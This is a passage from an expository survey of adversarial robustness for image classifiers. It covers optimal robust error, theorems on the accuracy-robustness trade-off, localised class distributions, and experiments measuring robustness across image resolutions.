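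Euclidean perturbations gave more informative results. Using 5,000 pictures per class, the 2021 study found that the lowest possible robust error stayed at zero up to an ε of about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a picture, perturbations of these sizes change each pixel value by about 0.11 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10.

Other digits conflict sooner. Dai and colleagues calculated the optimum for telling apart the digits 1, 4 and 7, where guessing has an error of 67%:

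| Euclidean ε | 1,000 training pictures per digit | 1,000 test pictures per digit | All training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 21.8% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 39.9% | not calculated |

Robustly trained networks of the time did much worse than these optima. In the first study, adversarial training stopped converging above an ε of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is less than half the perturbation size at which the lowest possible robust error first rises above zero.

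For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues compared the optima with the best networks that had certified robustness, which means a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the label:

| Dataset | Euclidean ε | Optimum | Certified error of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | close to 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

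Dai and colleagues also give the second optimum as zero, but their result for the digits 1, 4 and 7 implies that it is at least about 0.1%. A certified error includes inputs on which the proof method fails even though no attack exists, so the networks may be somewhat more robust than the table suggests.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks also showed a large gap between their robust error and the optimum. On a CIFAR-10 task with planes, birds and ships, the robust error of such a network did not fall much below 60% at an ε for which the optimum was near zero. Stronger attacks could only increase this error. Both numbers refer to the training pictures, so the gap reflects a failure to fit those robustly, not poor performance on new pictures.

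Several experiments looked for the cause. The 2021 study tested whether the gap arises because networks minimise cross-entropy instead of the number of errors. It compared a network's cross-entropy on the two Fashion-MNIST classes with the lowest possible value:

| Cross-entropy on training pictures | ε = 4.6 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
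| Adversarial training with softened labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

Guessing gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the networks came fairly close to the optimum. The gap in the number of errors was larger, which suggests that the choice of loss causes part of that gap. The softened labels came from the optimal classifier and set how confident the network should be about each picture, with a minimum confidence in the correct class.

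A larger network lowered the cross-entropy at ε = 5.0 from 0.45 to 0.42, but changing the activation function made no significant difference. On the CIFAR-10 task with three classes, larger networks helped only at ε = 1, the smallest ε tested. Dai and colleagues also tried removing the pictures that even the optimal classifier can't reliably label, which at ε = 3 raised the network's robust error on the full training set from 57% to 64%.

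### Why a finite sample has too few conflicts

The computed minimum errors are exact for the sampled images, but they can be far below the true minimum for the distribution the images come from, because two high-dimensional distributions can overlap heavily even when no two sampled points are close together.

The Gaussian task with centres at distance 2 from the origin shows how large the difference can be. In 3,072 dimensions, the optimal robust error is 50% at ε = 2. But two random inputs from different classes are typically about 78 apart, so the adversary can bring them together only when ε reaches about 39. Even among the 25 million pairs in a sample of 5,000 inputs per class, the closest are still about 73 apart. The optimal robust error on the sample is therefore zero until ε reaches about 36. A classifier can achieve zero error by memorising the sample and giving every input the label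 of the nearest sampled point, but such a classifier is of little use on new inputs.

In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues measured this effect on Gaussian data in up to about 100 dimensions, using cross-entropy, and found that the gap between the sample's optimum and the true one grew with the dimension. On all three image datasets, the optimum also rose as they added pictures. In the table for the digits 1, 4 and 7, the optimum at ε = 3 likewise rises from 8.8% for 1,000 pictures per digit to 11.0% for the full training set, which has about six times as many. Training and test samples of equal size have similar optima, but this doesn't show that either is close to the true optimum, since both samples have too few conflicts.

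The lowest robust error found on a sample is mainly at risk of being too low. The classifier that is best for the whole distribution has about the same robust error on a large random sample as it has overall, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The lowest error on the sample can therefore exceed the true minimum only by random variation, which is a fraction of a percentage point for the full set of 1s, 4s and 7s. If the training pictures are a random sample of such digits, every classifier must have a robust error of about 11% or more at ε = 3.

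An optimum of zero shows only that the sampled pictures have no conflicts, and other pictures from the same distribution might. Adding pictures may not settle the question, because *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost can grow exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the 50,000 training pictures are therefore compatible with a perfectly robust classifier, but they don't establish that one exists for photographs in general.

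## Tasks on which accuracy and robustness conflict

The optimal robust error is the robust error of the most robust classifier for a task, which may not be the most accurate one. It can be high even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. In the earlier task with two equally common Gaussian classes, the optimal robust error is 15.9% at ε = 1, and the same flat boundary minimizes both ordinary and robust error. If a task's most accurate classifier is fragile and a slightly less accurate one is not, the conflict can be severe even though the optimal robust error is low.

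### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task with such a conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- **Strong feature:** it equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- **Weak features:** there are d of them, each an independent normal number with mean my and standard deviation 1, where m is small.

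With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and m = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate for every ε below 1. The most accurate classifier uses both the strong and weak features. Its ordinary error is about 0.05%, but its robust accuracy (1 minus its robust error) is at most 0.6%.

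Tsipras and colleagues proved that this happens to every accurate classifier. If ε is at least 2m, a classifier with ordinary error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

To see why, we can call an input consistent if its strong and weak features point to the same label, and mixed if they point to opposite labels. Before the attack, the weak features always point to the true label, so a share p of inputs are consistent and a share 1 − p are mixed. If the classifier's error rate is A on consistent inputs and B on mixed ones, then δ = pA + (1 − p)B.

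The attack turns each consistent input into a mixed one on which only the strong feature points to the true label, so the classifier is right if it follows that feature. Following the strong feature is an error on inputs that were mixed before the attack, so the classifier does so with probability B. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability A when the attack changes an input that was already mixed. Its accuracy under attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A, which is at most p/(1 − p) times δ because p is at least one half.

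For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the figures in the last row. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so no classifier has robust accuracy above 95%, and the optimal robust error is exactly 5% for any ε from 0.06 up to 1. Classifiers can also come close to the figures in the other rows. For example, a system that used the strong feature on a random fifth of inputs and the weak features on the rest would have 98.9% ordinary accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

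The conflict depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 takes a perturbation of Euclidean length 6, whereas reversing the strong feature takes one of length 2. An adversary limited by Euclidean length that could disguise the weak features in this way could therefore also reverse the strong one.

The training objective determines whether a classifier has higher ordinary accuracy or higher robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained with full knowledge of the distribution, for m of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. When trained to minimise a standard loss, the classifier has more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. When trained to minimise the same loss under attack, its ordinary and robust accuracy both equal p.

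Trained networks showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 92.2% accuracy, and an attack with an ℓ∞ ε of 8/255 reduced this to zero. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered the ordinary accuracy to 79.6%. A linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s also behaved much as in the theory. After ordinary training it used even pixels barely correlated with the label, and after adversarial training it ignored every pixel below a certain correlation.

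Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy, though. With few training images, it improved accuracy, especially on MNIST. A drop under one training method also doesn't show that every classifier must lose accuracy.

### The distance between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that common image datasets lack the overlap between classes that the synthetic task relies on. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs regrouped into nine broad classes.

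| Dataset | Usual ε | Twice the usual ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Two images conflict only if they are at most 2ε apart, and every distance in the last two columns is larger than that. These distances exclude a few bad examples. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet pictures are labelled both as a cat and as a dog. Including these would make the smallest distance zero.

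If the classes of a task are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation shorter than r leaves an input within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so this classifier makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. Its output also doesn't need to change abruptly, because moving an input changes its distance to each class by at most the length of the move. Bastounis and colleagues note in their survey that limiting a network's sensitivity must lower its accuracy in some scenarios, but tasks with separated classes avoid this conflict.

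In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes are not separated. Any input could have come from either class, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distribution has no outer limit.

The theorem concerns whole distributions, but the table describes samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that close pairs of inputs from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contained none. This is weak evidence, because a sample from the Tsipras task would contain none either. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 inputs, the closest two inputs of different classes would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the ε of 0.06 at which the conflict is severe.

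Their control experiment supports this. When they gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the closest pair with different labels was still 0.125 apart, about four times the usual ε. A perfectly robust classifier could therefore exist for the randomly labeled samples too, yet no classifier could predict the random label of a new image. The real labels raise the smallest distance from 0.125 to 0.212, but they raise the average distance to the nearest image with a different label only from 0.476 to 0.479. Most of the separation therefore comes from images being far apart whatever their class.

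Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks on the test images. The networks reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so a network of ordinary size can represent a robust classifier for those images. This doesn't show that any classifier would be as robust on new images.

Their evidence about existing training methods is stronger. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93% on its training images but only 44% on test images, so much of the shortfall was a failure to generalise. They also tested TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in a network's output when its input is perturbed. On SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2% and ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout had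 not reached a limit set by the task.

### Unequal classes and repeated information

For Gaussian classes, a conflict can arise simply because one class is rarer than the other. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* solves this case exactly. Let the two centres lie at distance μ on either side of the origin, with unit variance in every direction, and let the class on the positive side have a share π of the inputs. The most accurate classifier switches labels at the position

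ln((1 − π)/π) / (2μ)

on the line through the centres. The most robust classifier for a Euclidean ε below μ follows the same formula with μ − ε in place of μ.

The adversary in effect moves the centres closer together. This weakens the evidence from the input but leaves the class shares unchanged, so the best classifier under attack leans further towards the common class. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and both classifiers switch at the origin. The paper's example has μ = 1, a rare class with a 20% share, and ε = 0.5. Its formulas give these errors:

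| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error | Share of the rare class mislabelled without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, switches at 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Most robust, switches at 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always gives the common label | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does worse than one that ignores its input. The most robust classifier gains only about two percentage points over the most accurate one, by misclassifying most of the rare class. Classifiers that switch classes at a point between 0.69 and 1.39 offer the best compromises between accuracy and robustness. The proof combines the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality with a classical result on statistical tests to show that, for any classifier, some classifier with a flat boundary is at least as accurate and at least as robust.

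With three classes in a row, the most robust classifier can be one that never predicts the middle class, even when the most accurate classifier still predicts it. The most robust classifier can also change abruptly when ε changes slightly, which never happens with two classes.

Low-dimensional structure in the data can ease the conflict. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) studied inputs with d coordinates that depend on only k hidden variables. In the simplest version, the hidden variables follow two Gaussian classes with unit variance, and a matrix W maps them to an input. They proved that the gap between the robust and ordinary error of the most accurate classifier tends to zero as ε becomes small compared with the smallest factor by which W stretches a vector. If every coordinate of the input has unit variance within each class and W stretches all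 directions equally, that factor is √(d/k).

For example, let d = 784, the pixel count of an MNIST digit, and k = 14, an estimate of how many dimensions the digits vary in. W then stretches distances by a factor of 7.5, so a perturbation of length 1 shifts the hidden variables by at most 0.13. If the hidden class centres are each 2 from the origin, the most accurate classifier's error rises from 2.3% to only 3.1% under attack, compared with 15.9% when the adversary can perturb the hidden variables directly.

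The protection comes from many coordinates carrying the same hidden information, so the adversary has to change all of them. Having few dimensions alone is not enough. If W copied the 14 hidden variables into 14 pixels and left the other 770 blank, it would stretch nothing, and the robust error would be 15.9% again. In the Tsipras task, each weak feature has its own independent noise, so the inputs vary in every dimension.

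A classifier also has to use the repetition. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses only the first coordinate stays fragile however large d/k becomes. But training doesn't require knowing W, since adversarially training a linear classifier also closes the gap under the same condition.

### The cost of small regions near the boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much robustness can cost across a broad family of tasks. The inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, and their density stays between two positive constants. This premise rules out any gap between the classes, so the separated classes of Yang and colleagues fall outside the family. The label is 0 or 1 and may be random, with a probability of being 1 that varies from point to point. The most accurate classifier answers 1 wherever this label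 probability is at least one half. Two numbers describe how the label probability behaves:

- **Smoothness, β:** for β up to 1, the label probability differs by at most a constant times t^β between points a distance t apart. Larger values of β also restrict its derivatives.
- **Margin exponent, α:** the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means fewer inputs with nearly random labels.

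Zhang and colleagues compare every classifier with the ordinary error of the most accurate one. A classifier's ordinary excess is its ordinary error minus this benchmark, and its robust excess is its robust error at Euclidean perturbation size r minus the same benchmark. Let S be the probability that an input lies within r of a point to which the classifier gives a different label. Then for every classifier and every distribution,

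½(ordinary excess + S) ≤ robust excess ≤ ordinary excess + S.

The proof treats each input separately. If the classifier gives the same label everywhere within r of the input, the adversary can't change the label, and the input adds the same amount to both excesses. If both labels occur within r, the adversary can always force an error. The most accurate classifier is wrong at most half the time at that input, so the input's robust excess is between one half and 1. S depends only on where the inputs lie and where the classifier's boundary runs, while the robust error also depends on the true labels.

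A long boundary therefore reduces robustness, and on some tasks shortening it reduces accuracy. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit interval, with β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, and the probability of label 1 is about 0.51 along some stretch except in a region of width 0.01, where it is 0.49. A classifier that answers 1 throughout the stretch adds about 0.0002 to its ordinary error. If it instead answers 0 in the region, it creates two boundaries and puts about 0.0004 of all inputs within r of one of them. Both amounts are a few times r.

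The margin exponent limits how many such regions there can be. In all of them the label probability is within 0.01 of one half, so together they can cover only about √0.01, or a tenth, of the interval. About ten regions fit in that space, and erasing all of them would reduce accuracy by an amount on the order of 0.001. Erasing narrower regions would reduce accuracy less, and fewer wider regions would fit.

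In general, the most costly regions have a width of about r^(1/(β+1)). If αβ is below 1, the total cost grows in proportion to

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),

which is r^0.75 for β = 1 and α = ½. All these rates hold up to constants that Zhang and colleagues don't calculate, so they show how the cost grows but give no percentage for a particular dataset.

If αβ is above 1, the margin condition keeps the number of small regions from growing without limit as r shrinks. The boundary's size therefore stays bounded, and the penalty is proportional to r. When αβ is exactly 1, the penalty is also proportional to r if β is at most 1. If β is larger, regions of many different widths each contribute about r, and the total grows like r ln(e/r). For β = 1, linear growth begins at α = 1, where the label probability crosses one half at a steady slope.

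Accuracy and robustness conflict on the hardest tasks in the family, even if the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly. They don't conflict if the probability of label 1 never drops below one half, because a classifier that always predicts 1 is then both perfectly stable and as accurate as possible.

Learning from n examples adds a separate error term, proportional to n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). In the one-dimensional example this is n^(−0.5), or 0.001 for a million examples, which matches the error added by the attack at r = 0.0001. More data reduces only the learning term. If the label probability is smoother in some directions than in others, the error added by the attack is determined by the roughest direction alone, while the learning term is determined by a harmonic mean of the smoothnesses.

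The added error also depends on whether the adversary adapts to the classifier. Xing and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the attack does not depend on the learned classifier, the corresponding term is r^(β(1+α)) for β up to 1. In the example, this is r^1.5, or one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

Zhang and colleagues reach the best possible rate with a classifier that divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial in each. The cells must be at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide, so that the fit smooths away regions too small to be worth keeping. A practical version chooses the cell sizes by testing candidates under attack on held-out data. On 569 breast tumour cases with three measurements each, this version's error averaged 6.4% over 17 perturbation sizes, against 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained networks.

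### How much accuracy robustness costs

Erasing regions improves robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated the exchange rate by requiring a classifier to keep its expected ordinary excess below some budget b on every task in the family. Their result covers β up to 1 and αβ below 1. For β = 1 and α = ½, the attack contributes the following to the robust excess on the hardest tasks, again up to constants:

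| Budget b | Contribution of the attack | At r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to r^1.5 | r^0.5 | 0.01 for b = 0.000001 |
| From r^1.5 to r^0.75 | r/b^(1/3) | 0.005 for b = 0.000008, and 0.002 for b = 0.000125 |
| Above r^0.75 | r^0.75 | 0.001 for b = 0.001 |

A classifier with a very small budget has to keep regions as narrow as r. The example can contain about a hundred of these, and each exposes about r of the inputs to attack. As the budget grows, the classifier can erase wider regions, until erasing more would add as much robust error as it removes. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the robust excess followed this pattern, staying nearly constant for small budgets, then falling and levelling off.

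The budget can't be smaller than the learning term, because no classifier learned from n examples could meet a smaller one. In one dimension, a budget of one in a million would require on the order of a trillion examples. With less data, learning errors hide part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Once the attack adds more error than learning does, no method can achieve the best rate for both kinds of error across the family. Zhang and colleagues give the example of r = 1/√n, again with β = 1 and α = ½ in one dimension. The best possible robust excess then shrinks like n^(−3/8), but for a method with the best rate for ordinary error, it shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3). The ratio grows without limit, but only like n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples and 2.4 for a billion.

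## Data confined to small regions of the input space

The limit for widely spread classes weakens as a class's maximum density U grows, and U may be enormous for photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal based the main reply to the inevitability theorems on this point in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They wanted to reconcile those theorems with the apparent robustness of human vision and the proven partial robustness of some defences. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a tiny part of the input space, and that such a classifier always exists if the classes occupy regions that are far enough apart.

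### Localised classes

A class distribution in n dimensions is (C, ε, δ)-localised if at least 1 − δ of its mass lies in a set of volume at most C exp(−nε). For example, a class spread evenly over a cube of side 0.9 is (1, 0.105, 0)-localised, because the cube's volume is 0.9ⁿ, or about exp(−0.105n).

The 2023 paper called such distributions "concentrated". Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, changed the term to "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Localization compares a class's distribution with ordinary volume and, unlike concentration of measure, doesn't depend on how distance is defined.

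A distribution can be localised and also show concentration of measure. Inputs spread evenly over a cube become more localised as the cube shrinks. But if distance is the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ, the concentration function stays the same, because shrinking the cube doesn't change that number.

### Why robustness requires a localised class

The first theorem assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, that the data lie at least 0.1 from its surface, and that the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, with ε ≤ 0.1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ under the corrupted-instance definition, then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-localised, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

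Robust error is an average over the classes, so some class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class, and let A₋ be the set of inputs for which every point within ε lies in A. An input from this class is safe only if it lies in A₋, so A₋ contains a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the class.

The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical theorem about the volumes of sets, then bounds the volume of A₋. Expanding A₋ by ε in every direction gives a set that still fits inside A, and the inequality implies

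Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A₋)^(1/n) + ε Vol(B)^(1/n),

where B is the whole ball. Since A lies inside B, Vol(B) is at least Vol(A), and therefore

Vol(A₋) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) Vol(A).

In the simplest case, the region is a ball of radius 1. Removing a shell of thickness 0.1 leaves a ball of radius 0.9, which in 3,072 dimensions has almost none of the original volume.

If K classes are equally common, each class has a robust error of at most Kδ, so every class is localised with Kδ in place of δ. For ten classes and a robust error of 5%, at least half of each class lies in an exponentially small region.

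The theorem implies less when C is larger. Suppose 95% of inputs are dogs and 5% are cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at every ε, however widely the dogs are spread. Its region for "dog" is the entire ball, so C takes its largest possible value and the theorem implies very little. This agrees with the limit for widely spread classes, which does not apply to a class whose predicted region fills more than half the space.

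The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption about the ball's surface. If all the data lie within 0.9 of the centre, they occupy at most a fraction 0.9ⁿ of the ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds only that the class is small compared with its own predicted region. Pal and colleagues infer from human vision that natural image classes are localised, but this inference is informative only if we know how large a region people would assign to each class. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the values of C, ε and δ for human vision on ImageNet are unknown.

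### When localisation is enough

Small volume doesn't guarantee robustness. If two classes shared the same small region, even ordinary accuracy would be low. Another example from the 2023 paper shows that classes that barely overlap can also conflict.

Two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and still have members close to the other class. Suppose every coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. The first coordinate is almost exactly zero in class 1, the second coordinate is almost exactly zero in class 2, and all other coordinates are uniform. Each class is then a thin slab whose volume can be arbitrarily small. In 3,072 dimensions, random members of the two classes are typically 45 apart. But because the slabs cross, a class 1 input whose second coordinate is t lies only about |t| from class 2.

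A good classifier labels a point "class 2" when its second coordinate is within ε of zero and "class 1" otherwise. It is robustly correct on all of class 2 and fails on class 1 only when the second coordinate is within 2ε of zero. If the classes are equally common, its robust error is about ε, which is optimal according to the transport formula. No classifier does better than guessing at ε = 0.5, however thin the slabs are.

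Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. A task is (ε, δ, γ)-strongly localised if each class k has a set S_k with two properties:

- **Coverage:** S_k holds at least 1 − δ of class k.
- **Separation:** at most γ of class k lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Their second theorem shows that every such task has a classifier with robust error at most δ + γ. The classifier gives label k to points that are within ε of S_k and farther than ε from every other class's set. Its labels elsewhere can be arbitrary. If an input lies in its own class's set and is farther than 2ε from the others, a perturbation of length ε leaves it within ε of its own set and farther than ε from the rest, so the classifier labels it correctly. At most a fraction δ of each class lies outside its set, and at most a fraction γ lies within 2ε of another class's set, which gives the bound.

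Separation between the sets is enough to make the classifier robust, and the proof never uses their volumes. Separation similarly made the rule that picks the nearest class robust when all classes were at least 2ε apart. Because the proof needs only the basic properties of a distance, the 2024 paper states the theorem for any distance measure.

Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might reduce the required separation from 2ε to ε. The conflict graph rules this out for Euclidean distance. If one class is at a single point and the other is at a point 1.5ε away, the classes are more than ε apart, but the adversary can move both to the midpoint, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.

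### A class gathered around one point

Pal and colleagues constructed a task on the unit sphere to show how a localised class avoids the earlier limits. Distances are measured along the surface. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, class 2 is uniformly distributed over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

The density of class 1 at a distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ. The points at distance θ form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ, so the two factors cancel and the distance from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The density is unbounded near P, so U is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues for the sphere gives no guarantee for class 1.

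A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes. The paper's half-space classifier labels points within 0.1 of P as class 1. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can push a tenth of class 1 across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2, so the robust error is about 5%. At ε = 0.1, the classifier fails on all of class 1.

In 100 dimensions, nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, at a distance of about 1.57 from P. Moving the cut out to 0.6 therefore reduces the robust error at ε = 0.5 to below 1 in 100,000.

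Class 2 fills almost the whole sphere, so this task also shows that only one of the two classes has to be localised. The stronger conclusion for equally common classes holds in the ball because the data lie away from its surface. A sphere has no edge, so the same reasoning does not apply to it.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that the theorems don't show how to find the sets S_k for real data. Pal and colleagues did build a classifier for the special case where each class lies near a low-dimensional flat surface. The classifier reconstructs an input from a small number of training images and returns the most common label among them. They proved that the label stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input.

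On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, this classifier was about 97% accurate. Attacks of length 0.4 inside its polyhedra reduced the accuracy of a randomised smoothing classifier to below the 10% expected from guessing, but provably didn't change this classifier's labels. The comparison favours this classifier because the attacks were confined to regions where its labels can't change.

### Measuring the volume of image classes

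In their conference slides, Pal and colleagues call the impossibility theorems "vacuous for natural data-distributions". They had not measured the volume of any natural image class. The volume estimates by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, date from June 2026 and cover three datasets:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
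- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 synthetic images, which the classifier has to match to the ten image generators that produced them.

They shrank the same pictures to several sizes, which changes the dimension but keeps the content. For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the pictures vary most, next most, and so on. They then fitted a box aligned with these directions around all the pictures in the class and calculated

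λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The box then has the same volume as a cube of side exp(−λ). The unit cube has λ = 0, and a larger λ means a more localised class.

| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

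For VegSeed, the side of the equivalent cube falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would shrink exponentially with the dimension even if λ stayed constant, so it shrinks faster when λ rises.

In terms of λ, the threshold given earlier for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is a mean squared change of about λ/π per value. For the average VegSeed class, this threshold is 0.25 at 32 × 32, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. At 96 × 96 it rises to 0.93, which is almost enough to turn an all-black picture white.

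The bound is clearly uninformative for these images, but the exact values of λ and its rise with resolution are much less certain.

A box drawn around a set of pictures has zero volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, and 96 × 96 colour pictures have 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. The size of the box along many directions may depend more on the chosen alterations than on how seeds vary.

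Even with independent pictures, λ would rise misleadingly with resolution. When the number of pictures barely exceeds the number of dimensions, some principal components have almost no variation in the sample, and the box is too thin along them. For 30,000 independent Gaussian pictures, random matrix theory predicts that this effect raises λ by about 0.4 from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96. The measured rises are between 1.4 and 2.1, so the effect probably doesn't explain all of them, though it should be stronger with altered copies because they contain less independent information. The box also causes an error in the other direction, because the smallest region that holds most of a class can be much smaller than a box around all of it.

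λ can also rise without the task becoming harder, because pixels are redundant. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly equal, so most of the added dimensions vary little. In the extreme case of the enlarged MNIST digits, the data have zero volume and λ is infinite, but the difficulty of the task is unchanged.

These images occupy little of the cube mainly because they are pictures, and restricting them to one class reduces the volume by a smaller factor. At 96 × 96, λ for the average class exceeds λ for the whole dataset by only 0.60 for VegSeed, 0.41 for Food-30 and 0.24 for ResynthDB. The boxes also don't measure the distance between classes. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues places a condition on that distance, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the condition generally intractable to check for real images.

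### Attacks at four resolutions

Since the theory gives no answer for these images, they turned to experiments. They combined each of four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training, or one of two defences that clean the input by compressing or denoising it. Training each combination separately on three datasets at four resolutions gave 192 networks. They then used an attack to search for the smallest change to each correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer.

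The next table gives the size of the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The study reports mean squared changes, which the table converts into two other measures.

| Dataset | Root-mean-square change per value, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
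| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As described earlier, the change per value falls as the images get larger. For ResynthDB at 400 × 400, it is less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. A few networks departed from this trend. On ResynthDB, for instance, the mean squared change for a MobileNet with compressed inputs rose slightly between 64 × 64 and 128 × 128.

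The Euclidean length of the change rises, however, because a larger picture has more values to change. The networks therefore became more fragile per value but less fragile by Euclidean length, the measure that most of the theorems use. The change per value would have stayed the same if the networks had handled larger pictures as well as the averaging argument allows. It would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 if the Euclidean length had stayed the same, as in the limits for concentrated distributions. The measured change per value fell by factors between 2.4 and 4.8.

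Networks based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, resize every picture to 224 × 224, so their input size is fixed. On VegSeed, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version still fell tenfold as the original resolution rose. The attacker could control finer detail in the larger pictures, which may affect robustness more than the size of the network's input does.

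Higher resolution also improved accuracy on unperturbed images. Networks for large images could therefore have higher robust accuracy under very small perturbations than networks for small images, even though their robust accuracy fell sooner as the perturbations grew.

### Choosing the wrong label

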